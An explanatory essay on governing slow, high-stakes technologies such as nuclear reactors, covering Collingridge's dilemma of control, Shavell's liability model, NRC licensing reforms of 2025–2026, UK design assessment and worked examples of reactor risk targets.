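# Governing slow-to-build, high-stakes technologies with a mix of policy tools, and what carries over to frontier AI

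## Slow-to-build, high-stakes technologies and why governments combine tools

A company spends years preparing a new nuclear reactor design and taking it through a safety regulator's review. Construction takes several more years, and the plant may run for decades. Most plants never have a serious accident, but accidents at a few have harmed people who never agreed to the risk. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe.

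Reactors, new medicines and new airliners are examples of technologies that share three features. They have long lead times, meaning that years pass between the decision to build or develop them and their first ordinary use. The stakes are high, because one failure can injure or kill many people. They also depend on public trust, because the people who bear the risk can't check the technology's safety themselves. A drug company tests a compound in the laboratory and then in growing groups of patients before doctors can prescribe it widely, and a rare side effect may still be discovered only after the drug is on sale. An aircraft maker builds and flies test aircraft before any airline can carry passengers in the new model, and those passengers can't inspect the wings or the software.

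Governments manage these technologies with a policy mix, meaning several tools that they apply to one technology at the same time. The mix has to be judged by its combined effect. A licence is a public authority's permission for an activity that would otherwise be illegal. It usually comes with conditions and can be withdrawn. Safety standards state how safe a plant, drug or aircraft must be, and inspectors check whether the operator meets them. Staged deployment introduces a technology in steps, and each larger step depends on evidence from the one before. Subsidy moves part of the cost or the financial risk from investors to taxpayers or customers. Liability rules settle who pays the victims of an accident, and how much. Public consent gives the people who will live with the risk a say in whether and where a project goes ahead.

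It would be simpler to find the best of these tools and use only that one. The trouble starts with timing.

### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued that a government can change a technology's course early in its life, but knows too little about the harms at that stage to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In Croy's retelling (*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996), engineers and lawmakers could have altered the car with little trouble in 1908, but nobody could foresee polluted air or the damage from lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but changing the car by then meant also changing the many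 things that had grown up around it.

Collingridge looked for four signs that a technology would be hard to correct: a long lead time, large units, high capital cost and dependence on special infrastructure. According to Genus and Stirling, he applied them to cases including nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. A long lead time delays the discovery of mistakes, and by then the owner of a large, expensive unit has spent most of the money. Special infrastructure is worth little if the technology fails. Large units may well be cheaper to run, which benefits the owner in good times, but society faces a slow and expensive correction if the decision turns out to be wrong.

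Reactors show all four signs. Drugs and aircraft are also slow and costly to develop, but they are easier to govern because a regulator can stop the sale of a medicine or ground a fleet within days, and other medicines and aircraft can take over some of the work. This doesn't help the people harmed before the regulator acts, but it can limit further harm. A half-built reactor can't be withdrawn and replaced in this way, which is one reason fission is the hardest test of a policy mix.

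Collingridge also described how planners can persuade themselves to choose the inflexible option, a process he called the hedging circle. An electricity planner who fears shortages forecasts high demand and orders large plants to meet it. Consumers adjust to the extra supply, so demand rises and the forecast looks right. Investing in efficiency or smaller plants then seems riskier, although the planner never tested that option.

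Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover mistakes quickly and cheaply and undo them at little cost. Croy raises the serious objection that flexibility costs money, and nobody can work out how much is worth buying in the early days, when, by Collingridge's own account, nobody can predict the harms. Anyone who thinks flexibility is worth the price is already predicting how bad the mistakes will be.

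Croy responds to the dilemma by treating ignorance as a matter of degree. The makers of an electric car in 1990 could foresee far more than the makers of a petrol car in 1908. Similarly, the regulator of a new reactor of a familiar type can draw on the record of earlier plants. This weakens the dilemma but does not remove it. A regulator with partial knowledge needs some tools that act before the technology is in use, based on the best available prediction, and others that act afterwards, when that prediction has failed.

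### Counting tools and goals

A second reason for combining tools is that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has goals. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen derived this rule in the early 1950s by treating the aims of a policy as given and the means as unknowns in a set of equations. Suppose that a single instrument $x$ affects two outcomes, $y_1 = a_1x$ and $y_2 = a_2x$. Setting $x$ to get the first outcome right also fixes the second, which will be right only by luck. A second instrument that works independently of the first adds a second unknown, so the government can reach both goals.

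A government that wants new reactors also wants accidents to be very rare, someone to finance construction, victims to be compensated if an accident happens, and people nearby to accept the plant. Stricter safety conditions help prevent accidents, but they raise costs, which tends to make financing harder. Adjusting how strict those conditions are will not achieve all four goals.

The rule sets a rough minimum for the number of tools. It gives no guidance on which tools to choose, and it applies to a world where the government can describe their effects in neat equations. *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design* (del Rio and Howlett, 2013) points out that people often quote the rule as "one tool per goal", although Tinbergen expected real policies to be mixtures, with extra tools to control the side effects of the main one.

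### Why liability and regulation need each other

Even a single goal, preventing accidents, may call for more than one tool. In the classic paper on this, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1984) compares two ways of making a firm careful: letting victims sue after an accident (liability) and imposing safety rules beforehand (regulation). He argues that the choice between them depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

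A companion piece gives the mathematics. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm spends an amount $x$ on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, $p(x)$. An accident would do harm $h$. Society does best when the firm minimises

$$x + p(x)h,$$

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability the firm faces a different sum. It can't pay more than its assets, $y$, and victims sue it only with probability $q$, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to its source. So it minimises

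$$x + p(x)\,q\min\{h,y\}.$$

Whenever $q$ is below 1 or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm takes too little care because it won't have to pay for all of the damage. This is true even if it knows exactly how dangerous its plant is.

Regulation avoids this problem because the firm must meet the standard whether or not it could pay. But the regulator in the model doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, only how danger varies across firms. Its best option is to set a single standard suited to a firm of average risk. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little.

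Suppose the probability of an accident at a plant is $p(x) = 1/(1+x)$, where $x$ is the level of care, and that an accident would do harm $h$ of 4 at one plant and 196 at another. The ideal level of care is $\sqrt{h}-1$, which is 1 for the first plant and 13 for the second.

| Arrangement | Care at the safer plant | Care at the more dangerous plant | Average cost of care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
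| Ideal | 1 | 13 | 15.0 |
| Liability alone (assets of 50, half of victims' claims brought) | 0.4 | 4 | 23.2 |
| One standard for both plants, no liability | 9 | 9 | 19.0 |
| Best standard plus the same weak liability | 9 | 9 | 19.0 |
| Best standard plus stronger liability (assets of 192, three quarters of claims brought) | 1 | 11 | 15.2 |

With stronger liability, the regulator can lower the common standard from 9 to 1, because the threat of lawsuits keeps the dangerous plant careful and the safe plant no longer wastes money meeting the higher standard. This is why Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone.

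The fourth row matters more for reactors. If the possible harm is far beyond what the firm could pay, liability adds nothing to its care, and the firm does only what the standard requires. Shavell's model therefore doesn't support combining liability with regulation in every case. It suggests that regulation has to provide most of the prevention for the worst accidents, though liability may still compensate victims. Shavell accordingly concluded in the 1983 working-paper version of *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that regulators should directly constrain activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment.

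The model's case against regulation is weaker in practice for two reasons. First, a regulator that reviews plants one by one learns about each plant and can tailor its conditions instead of setting one standard for all, though this costs more to administer. Second, a regulator sometimes knows things that firms don't, for example because it collects accident reports from a whole industry. In Shavell's extension of the model, which allows for this, a standard can correct firms that underestimate a danger they all share, when the threat of a lawsuit would not.

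Governments may also have reason to relax one tool when they use another. Schwartzstein and Shleifer consider innovations that benefit society more than the innovator, where fear of lawsuits could deter useful work. They find that meeting a safety standard should in some situations protect a firm from liability altogether and in others only reduce the penalty. This makes sense only if the standard is good, since a fully protected firm has little reason to look for dangers the regulator missed.

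### Two meanings of "portfolio"

Policy writers often call a mix of tools a portfolio, a word investors use for a spread of bets. Both meanings apply here. Combining tools guards against the weakness of any one of them, as when regulation makes up for the limits of liability because a firm couldn't pay damages. Governments can also spread their bets in case they are wrong about the technology, by supporting several rival reactor designs, or reactors alongside other sources of power, so that the whole plan doesn't fail if one design does.

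Collingridge's case for keeping several technical options open belongs to the second kind. Genus and Stirling use it to warn against "picking winners" and heavily subsidising a favoured technology. Croy argues more mildly that when knowledge is scarce, developers should pursue varied alternatives, including some that are easy to correct, and narrow the set as they learn.

The two portfolios can conflict. Each additional reactor design needs its own safety review, and spreading orders over many designs means fewer copies of each, so builders and regulators have less chance to learn from repetition. A government with an excellent set of tools can still depend entirely on one bad design.

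### What makes a mix good

Adding tools doesn't reliably improve a policy. In del Rio and Howlett's framework, each of two tools has an effect of 1 when used alone. If together they achieve more than 2, they strengthen each other. At exactly 2, each adds its full effect. Between 1 and 2, the second tool helps, but less than it would by itself, and below 1 the pair does worse than a single tool. Del Rio and Howlett find that such conflicts are common because governments tend to add new tools to old ones over the years without redesigning the whole.

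In *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation*, the policy scholars Michael Howlett and Jeremy Rayner discuss three tests that help find such conflicts.

A policy mix is consistent when its tools reinforce each other in pursuit of a given goal. If an aviation regulator relies on pilots to report their own mistakes but fines every pilot who does, its two safety tools work against each other.

Coherence is whether a policy's goals can logically coexist. For example, a health ministry can't promise dying patients immediate access to a new drug and also promise that nobody will receive it until researchers have ruled out every rare side effect.

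Congruence means that goals and tools all push in the same direction. Suppose a government wants a series of identical reactors, because repetition lowers cost, but subsidizes only first-of-a-kind plants (the first full-scale unit of each new design). The goal is sensible and the subsidy may work as written, but developers will respond by producing one new design after another.

These three tests are more useful as questions than as measurements because none of them has a scale. A policy mix can also pass all three even though its standards are too weak.

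### Rules that change with the evidence

Regulation can also do harm. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, describes both technologies and regulations as bundles of opportunities and risks. A safety rule that lowers one risk may create another. Keeping a medicine off the market spares patients its side effects but denies them its benefits, and delaying a reactor may keep an older, dirtier power station running.

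The paper identifies four features that make emerging technologies difficult to regulate: regulators start with little information, the technology keeps changing, extreme outcomes are possible, and people react to the rules, for instance by evading or turning against them. For the first two problems, it recommends adaptive regulation as the default, meaning that the regulator plans from the start to revise its rules through periodic reviews and checks on what earlier rules achieved. For extreme outcomes, where waiting for experience could be disastrous, it recommends identifying them in advance and working through scenarios. Since some people will get around any rule, it also recommends that governments prepare to cope with harm as well as to prevent it.

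Economic theory gives some support to adopting new technologies gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the adoption of a new technology when society can learn about its risks over time. In the model, the best approach is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then speed up.

Regulators can rely more on evidence from a technology's use when that evidence arrives quickly. A new medicine can reach thousands of patients within months of approval, and their doctors' reports give the regulator something to act on. Reactors are few and serious accidents are rare, so a new design may run for years without revealing much about its worst failures. Investors have to commit their money long before that evidence exists, and a rule change halfway through construction can ruin them. Regulators therefore have to make much of their judgement about a reactor's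 safety before it operates.

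## Licensing: permission to build and to operate

The licence is the formal record of that judgement. In the United States, a company needs one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency with five commissioners, before it can build or run a nuclear power plant. The NRC can stop a project by refusing a licence, but it can't make a licensed company go ahead if the company decides that the plant is too expensive.

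### From application to licence

The core of an application is a safety analysis report, which describes the site and the design and analyzes what could go wrong. The company also files an environmental report, security and emergency plans, and evidence about its finances. NRC staff first check whether the application is complete enough to review. Once they accept it, specialists in fields such as fuel, earthquakes and control systems question the safety analysis, often through long rounds of written requests. Meanwhile, other staff study the environmental effects. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that Congress established in 1957, gives the commissioners a separate opinion on safety.

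People who object can ask for a contested hearing. They need standing, which means showing that the plant could harm them in some concrete way, and the NRC generally presumes this for anyone living within 50 miles of a proposed power reactor. They also need a contention, which is a specific dispute with the application. A claim that the flood analysis ignores the dam upstream could qualify, but a general claim that nuclear power is dangerous would not. If the contention is admissible, a licensing board hears evidence on it from the objectors, the company and the NRC staff.

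The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing for certain licences even when nobody objects. The Act doesn't specify the hearing's format or purpose, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). The commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have traditionally held it at the end of the licensing process to check their staff's work.

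If the NRC approves the application, the licence limits how the company may run the reactor and lists equipment that must be working while the reactor runs. An operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it.

### Four routes through the rules

Each licensing route is named after a part of the federal regulations. Part 50 is the older, two-step route, and Part 52 is the one-step route. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes both as mostly tailored to large light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and make up today's US fleet.

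Under Part 50, a company gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design, builds the plant while it finishes the details, and then applies for an operating licence. This suits a first-of-a-kind plant, because the company can start building before the design is final. But it has to spend most of the money without knowing whether it will get the operating licence. For example, the owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished it in the 1980s at a cost of about $6 billion, but the county refused to take part in emergency planning. By the time the NRC issued a full-power licence in 1989, the owner had agreed to close the plant.

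Under Part 52, the NRC decides earlier, by issuing a combined licence that gives permission to build and, if the finished plant passes a list of inspections and tests fixed in advance, to operate. Objectors get only a limited chance of another hearing before start-up. The company can also cite an early site permit, which settles questions about the location, or a design certification, which approves a design by regulation.

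The remaining risk under Part 52 is rigidity. Once the NRC has approved a design in detail, it must also approve many changes to it, and the builder of a first plant will want to make plenty. Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only reactors completed under Part 52. The NRC now suggests that some of the change requests there "may not have been important to safety", according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* in the trade magazine POWER.

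Part 53 is newer and optional. The commissioners affirmed it on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, 2026). It relies much more on probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how often accidents will happen by combining the failure rates of parts with the chains of events that lead to harm. Under Parts 50 and 52, this assessment mostly supplements fixed requirements. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that a Part 53 applicant instead proposes its own risk measures and targets, then shows that its design and operating plans protect the public. The assessment also helps determine which components need the strictest treatment and how extensive the emergency and security plans must be.

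The developer of a sodium-cooled reactor, for example, therefore has less need to negotiate exemptions from rules written for a different type of reactor. *Part 53*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, calls that mismatch a persistent source of delay. But the developer still has to estimate failure rates for parts with little operating history, and has few precedents to follow.

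Part 53 is easier for applicants in two other ways. An applicant only has to appear financially qualified, while Parts 50 and 52 require reasonable assurance that it can raise the money for construction. Campbell expects this to help companies that aren't utilities. If the NRC approves a design while licensing one plant, its staff and advisory committee can't reopen those findings when the developer later seeks certification, though members of the public can still challenge them.

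The NRC has proposed Part 57 for microreactors, which are small enough to build in a factory and ship. POWER (2026) reported that a qualifying design would have to contain no more than 10 metric tons of fuel and keep the radiation dose at the edge of its controlled area to one rem or less. One rem is about three times the average American's yearly dose from natural sources. *NRC Part 57*, a newsletter article, describes approvals that would cover a standard reactor and many later copies, with fuel loaded at the factory and possibly one operator supervising a fleet remotely. Supporters expect reviews to take six to twelve months, but no company has completed one yet.

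Part 57 would spare the developer repeated reviews of the same design, though each site would still have its own conditions. If the NRC missed a mistake in the single design review, every reactor built to that design would have it.

### What the 2025 order changed

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), which criticizes the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without weighing the downsides of having fewer reactors. The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and 12 months on an application to keep an existing one running. Only a failure by the applicant can pause these deadlines. The 2024 ADVANCE Act had set a 25-month deadline for new reactors, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

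The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces its deadline by requiring a fixed cap on what the agency can recover. The cap gives the NRC a reason to finish on time, but an agency close to its cap can save hours by asking fewer questions as well as by working more efficiently. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says it won't trade safety for the deadline. He told Reuters, "If it's something that has to take more time, we will take more time" (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

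The NRC also had 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to rewrite its own regulations, but it didn't finish in time. In May, POWER counted 27 planned rules under the order, of which the NRC had completed five; it usually completes three to six a year. Nieh admitted that month that some would be late, and in September he said the work would continue well into 2027.

The biggest item is a 553-page proposal of 1 July 2026, which bundles 17 changes to how companies site, license, build and modify reactors. The NRC had scheduled it for April under the title *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The most important changes for builders apply during construction. The NRC could no longer order a change to a certified design just to make plants more alike, and builders could depart from some approved details without an exemption. The NRC would also define more clearly which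 accidents a plant must be designed to withstand, to focus on "credible, realistic risks". The risk is that people will disagree about which accidents are credible until one happens. The NRC hoped to send the commissioners a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The new rule on contested hearings is final. The NRC published it on 3 November, and it covers hearings that the agency announces from 3 December 2026. National Law Review (2026) describes three tracks:

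| Track | Typical applications | Target for finishing the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A new reactor whose design the NRC hasn't already approved | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Focused | A combined licence using a certified design; licence renewals | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Expedited | Small increases in a plant's permitted power | Under six months |

The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) instead gives hearing limits of 18, 12 and 6 months. The 18- and 12-month figures appear to be the NRC's schedules for reviewing the whole application, which it uses to sort cases into tracks.

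NRC hearings used to wait for the staff's technical review. They will now start as soon as practicable after the licensing board admits a contention, and the agency's general counsel promised that a hearing will never be the slowest step in licensing. The test for standing stays the same. The agency also dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers, which would have hurt small local groups.

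Starting early has a drawback for objectors, who must argue about an application while the staff are still asking questions whose answers may change the case. Each hearing also has a standard completion date, after which anyone raising a new issue must meet the stricter test for reopening the record. An objector who spots a flaw in a late document may find it harder to get it heard than one who spots a flaw at the start.

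This matters more now that the public has fewer other chances to comment. The NRC has sped up some licence renewals by replacing full environmental impact statements with shorter assessments, which don't include a public comment period on a draft. Nieh told reporters that people can raise concerns about those reviews through the contested hearing. But taking part in a hearing requires standing and an admissible contention, while anyone can submit a comment.

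As of late 2026, some of the rules are finished and others are not. The committee change in the table comes from The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Part 53 | Final, in effect since 29 April 2026 |
| More flexible mandatory hearings | Final, in effect since 15 May 2026 |
| Reuse of Energy and War Department reactor reviews | Final, October 2026 |
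| Faster contested hearings | Final, for hearings announced from 3 December 2026 |
| Narrower role for the safety advisory committee | Due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December |
| July 2026 licensing rewrite | Proposed |
| Part 57 for microreactors | Proposed |
| Fusion machines | Proposed |

### One review in numbers

NuScale Power was the first company to win US certification for a small modular reactor, a type that is far smaller than a conventional reactor and meant to be built in a factory. The application it submitted at the end of 2016 ran to about 12,000 pages by its own count, and it made another two million pages of supporting material available to NRC auditors. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished the technical review in August 2020. Because a design certification is a regulation, the agency then had to take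 it through public rulemaking. The certification took effect in February 2023, more than six years after NuScale applied.

NuScale says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour developing the information for its application to the NRC. That figure includes engineering NuScale would have needed anyway to sell a working reactor, so it isn't the cost of the NRC's review, though people often quote it that way. Outsiders can't easily separate that engineering from the work done only for licensing. NuScale had to spend the money before it had sold any plants. Spread over ten plants, it would be over $50 million each.

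The NRC certified the design without settling questions about parts of the radiation shielding, possible leakage through a gas-monitoring system, and the long-term condition of the steam generator tubes. Any company wanting to build the plant would have had to resolve these. By then NuScale had moved on to a more powerful version that needed its own approval. That review took less than two years, which suggests that much of the effort in a first review goes into questions that don't have to be answered again. Meanwhile, in November 2023, NuScale and its first customers, a group of utilities in the western United States, cancelled their planned plant after its expected price rose and too few buyers signed up for the power.

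### Britain's design assessment

The United Kingdom also lets a developer have a design examined before it has a site. In the Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators review the design in stages and publish their concerns as they go, so the developer can learn of a serious objection while the design is still cheap to change. If the regulators are satisfied, they issue statements that the design is acceptable.

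These statements don't give anyone permission to build, and a company that wants to do so still needs a nuclear site licence, environmental permits and planning consent. The assessment is voluntary and slow. It took from 2007 to 2012 for the French EPR and from 2017 to 2022 for the Chinese-designed HPR1000.

In November 2025 a government taskforce under the economist John Fingleton concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear plants. The Fingleton review blamed overlapping regulators with no one in overall charge, a habit of adding more caution to decisions that were already cautious, and a culture that rewarded following procedure over getting good results. Its examples included measures costing about £700 million to protect fish at Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in Somerset. The review made 47 recommendations, including a single Commission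 for Nuclear Regulation to make the final decisions.

The fish example concerns environmental permission for one site, so a quicker Generic Design Assessment wouldn't have avoided it. The review's better argument is that each regulator can make a defensible demand within its own remit while nobody asks whether all the demands together are worth the money. That is a failure of the policy mix, and speeding up one licence won't fix it. But a single decision-maker has to be good at judging very different kinds of harm, and there is no second regulator to catch its mistakes.

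### Approving a product instead of a plant

Medicines and aircraft need a different kind of legal permission. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company files a new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including its trial results, manufacturing details and proposed label. Approval allows the company to sell the drug nationwide for the stated uses. An aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which confirms that the design meets airworthiness standards. The maker then needs approval of its production system, and each aircraft it builds needs its own airworthiness certificate.

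Comparisons of approval times need to account for when each regulator starts counting. The FDA aims to decide on most standard applications for new active ingredients about a year after submission, and on priority ones in about eight months. The FAA puts the time for a new aircraft type at roughly five to nine years. This difference doesn't show that the FDA is more efficient, because its count starts after the company has spent years on trials, which the FDA also supervises, while FAA engineers follow an aircraft through much of its design and testing. The NRC's 41 months on NuScale also leave out the discussions before the application.

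A more useful difference is that a type certificate covers a design, while a reactor licence covers a plant at one site. An airliner can fly from thousands of runways on one type certificate, and the maker can recover the cost of certification over hundreds of sales. Part of a reactor's review has to be local because it depends on the river, the ground and the people near the site. This is also why neighbours can contest a reactor licence, while people living under a flight path get no hearing on a type certificate. Design certification and Part 57 are both meant to separate the part of a reactor's review that is the same everywhere from the part that depends on the site. They save money only if developers then build the same design repeatedly.

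### How a legal category sets the burden

Licensing requirements can depend heavily on how the law defines a technology, as fusion machines show. A fission reactor is a "utilization facility" under the Atomic Energy Act, so a commercial one must go through the full set of federal reviews and mandatory hearings. Fusion joins light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. It has no chain reaction that could run out of control, and the reaction stops when the machine can't maintain the conditions it needs. The machine still produces radiation, and it may contain radioactive tritium fuel and components that have become radioactive in use.

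Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggested a hybrid approach to fusion, in which the more hazardous machines could fall under reactor-style rules. In April 2023 the commissioners chose instead to regulate fusion machines under the rules for by-product material, which cover radioactive sources in hospitals and industry. Congress backed this choice in the ADVANCE Act. By May 2026 the NRC had proposed a framework based on it, which POWER magazine called the country's first for fusion machines.

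A fusion developer applies for a licence to possess and use radioactive material, which requires neither a separate permit to construct a reactor nor a mandatory hearing. In most states, it can apply to the state government, which issues these licences under an agreement with the NRC. The lighter burden has a good basis in physics. But the commissioners chose this licensing category before anyone had built a commercial fusion plant, so they had to judge the hazards from designs. They therefore told staff to come back to them if a future machine looked much more hazardous than those then expected.

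The saving also comes from the category and applies to the whole class. A fission microreactor with little fuel may pose less danger than a large fusion plant with a lot of tritium, yet it starts with heavier legal duties. Part 57 would reduce that gap by tying eligibility to fuel and dose limits. Such limits track the hazard more closely than a category does, but they also give developers a reason to design plants that only just meet them.

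### Is licensing the bottleneck?

To support its case, Executive Order 14300 states that the United States authorised the construction of 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

This is weaker evidence against the NRC than it looks, because many projects stalled even after regulators had approved them. Between 2012 and 2018 the agency issued combined licences for 14 large reactors at eight sites. Utilities completed two at Vogtle, abandoned two half-built ones in South Carolina, and never started the other ten. In Britain, only one of the first four designs to pass the Generic Design Assessment, the EPR, has gone into construction.

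Review also takes up a modest share of a large project's time. Vogtle's owners applied for a combined licence in March 2008, received it in February 2012 and put Unit 3 into commercial operation in July 2023. The review took 46 of the 184 months, or a quarter. If the NRC had decided in 18 months and nothing else had changed, the project would have taken 13 years instead of a little over 15.

Applicants can also slow a review. Orano, a French nuclear fuel company, applied in 2026 to build a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. The NRC planned to finish its review by April 2027 but moved the date to June after Orano answered only about half of its questions on time (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027*, 2026). The original schedule was fast partly because the NRC expected the plant to resemble an earlier one that was never built, but it found fewer similarities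 than expected. Orano said the delay wouldn't affect its plan to start enrichment in 2031.

There are still good reasons to think licensing holds projects back. A count of licensed reactors leaves out any company that saw what NuScale paid and decided not to apply. Delay also costs much more once construction has begun, because the builder is paying workers on site and mounting interest. A month spent waiting for approval of a design change at Vogtle could cost far more than a month lost in 2009. If so, the July proposal's rules on changes during construction could be worth more to a builder of large reactors than the 18-month deadline, which gets most of the attention.

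The answer also depends on the size of the reactor. *NRC Part 57* puts the current review time at two to four years. Suppose a microreactor takes three years to license and, optimistically, one year to build and install. Review is then three quarters of the four-year total, and cutting it to nine months would reduce the total to less than two years.

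## Safety standards and inspection: how safe is safe enough

A reviewer with nine months instead of three years still has to decide whether a reactor is safe enough. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but leaves the regulator to work out what that means. For two decades, American regulators avoided putting a number on it. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, they made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and checked that the plant could withstand them, but didn't estimate the remaining risk. They had no method for doing so until 1975, when the NRC published the first full risk assessment of American reactors.

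### Putting a number on it

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and investigators later told the NRC to state what level of safety it was aiming for. Its 1986 safety goals start from the principle that nobody should bear a significant additional risk to life and health because of a nuclear plant, and two limits make this more precise. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. If one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, that limit is one in 2 million a year. For people within 10 miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer.

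Engineers can't easily design to a death rate, because it depends on the wind, the evacuation and where people live. The NRC therefore also looks at an earlier stage of an accident, using the core damage frequency, which is how often a plant is likely to suffer severe damage to its fuel. In 1983 the commissioners proposed a limit of one large core melt in 10,000 years of reactor operation. They left it out of the 1986 text, then in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". In the same decision they said such figures were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements.

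The NRC has therefore traditionally judged American plants by whether they meet the detailed regulations, and it uses the benchmark to help decide whether those regulations are strict enough. Part 53 relies more on calculated risk, but Campbell notes that even under Part 53, an operator doesn't have to demonstrate continuously that it is meeting its targets.

Britain starts with the risk to an individual and sets two thresholds. The upper one is the most risk anyone should have to tolerate. In 1992 guidance that the Office for Nuclear Regulation still publishes, the Health and Safety Executive set it at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, because few large groups of British workers faced more than that. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, at about the risk of dying on the roads. The lower threshold is one in a million per year, roughly the risk of being electrocuted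 at home. Risks below it are considered "broadly acceptable".

When a risk falls between the two lines, a company has to keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. This test comes from a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives no formula for "grossly" but starts from a factor of 10 for high risks. On that basis, a company might have to spend up to £10 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm. The legal duty continues below the lower line, but inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements there. Designers know this, and EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* shows that the British version of the EPR reactor took its safety objectives from the lower line.

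In aviation, the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* limits each kind of catastrophic system failure to about one in a billion flight hours. To set this limit, regulators started from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the one-in-10-million total among them. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

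| Regulator | What the target covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| NRC benchmark | Core damage at one reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| UK upper limit | Death of any member of the public from a large industrial plant | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| UK benchmark for new nuclear stations | Death of any member of the public | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| UK lower line | Death of any member of the public | 1 in a million a year |
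| UK range for large accidents | An accident at one site that eventually kills 100 or more people | Upper line 1 in 100,000 a year, lower line 1 in 10 million |
| FAA | Each type of catastrophic system failure | 1 in a billion flight hours |

These figures are easy to misread because their units differ. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and only just meets the limit for each of the 100 failures would have a catastrophe about once in 3,300 years. That is more often than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, even though the aviation number looks far stricter. The consequences also differ, since a damaged core may hurt nobody if the building around it holds.

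### A small risk assessment

Suppose a reactor loses its main cooling pumps once in 100 years. It has two backup cooling systems, either of which is enough, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the frequency of an accident is

$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\text{ per year.}$$

This is a hundred times better than the NRC's benchmark. But suppose both backups get their electricity from the same switchboard, which fails once in every 1,000 times they are needed. The frequency becomes

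$$\frac{1}{100}\times\left(\frac{1}{1{,}000}+\frac{999}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)\approx\frac{1}{91{,}000}\text{ per year.}$$

The switchboard is ten times more reliable than either backup system, yet it makes an accident eleven times more likely. Adding a third identical backup on the same switchboard would only reduce the accident rate to about one in 100,000 years. A backup that doesn't need the switchboard would be better. In ONR's example, an inspector who finds two emergency pumps relying on the same electrical supply may ask for one that runs on steam.

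A full assessment traces thousands of accident sequences. Operators can also be a shared cause of failures. At Three Mile Island, they misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. Analysts have good data on slips and lapses but much less on this kind of misunderstanding, so the human part of the calculation is often the least certain.

The best-known shared cause is the tsunami of 11 March 2011 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. An earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, the three running reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a wave of around 14 metres hit the plant, whose owner had prepared for less than 6 metres. It flooded generators and switchgear, many of them in basements, and the cores of all three reactors melted. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working, and staff used it to cool Units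 5 and 6. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, point out that the height of the seawall and the position of the generators were decided before construction.

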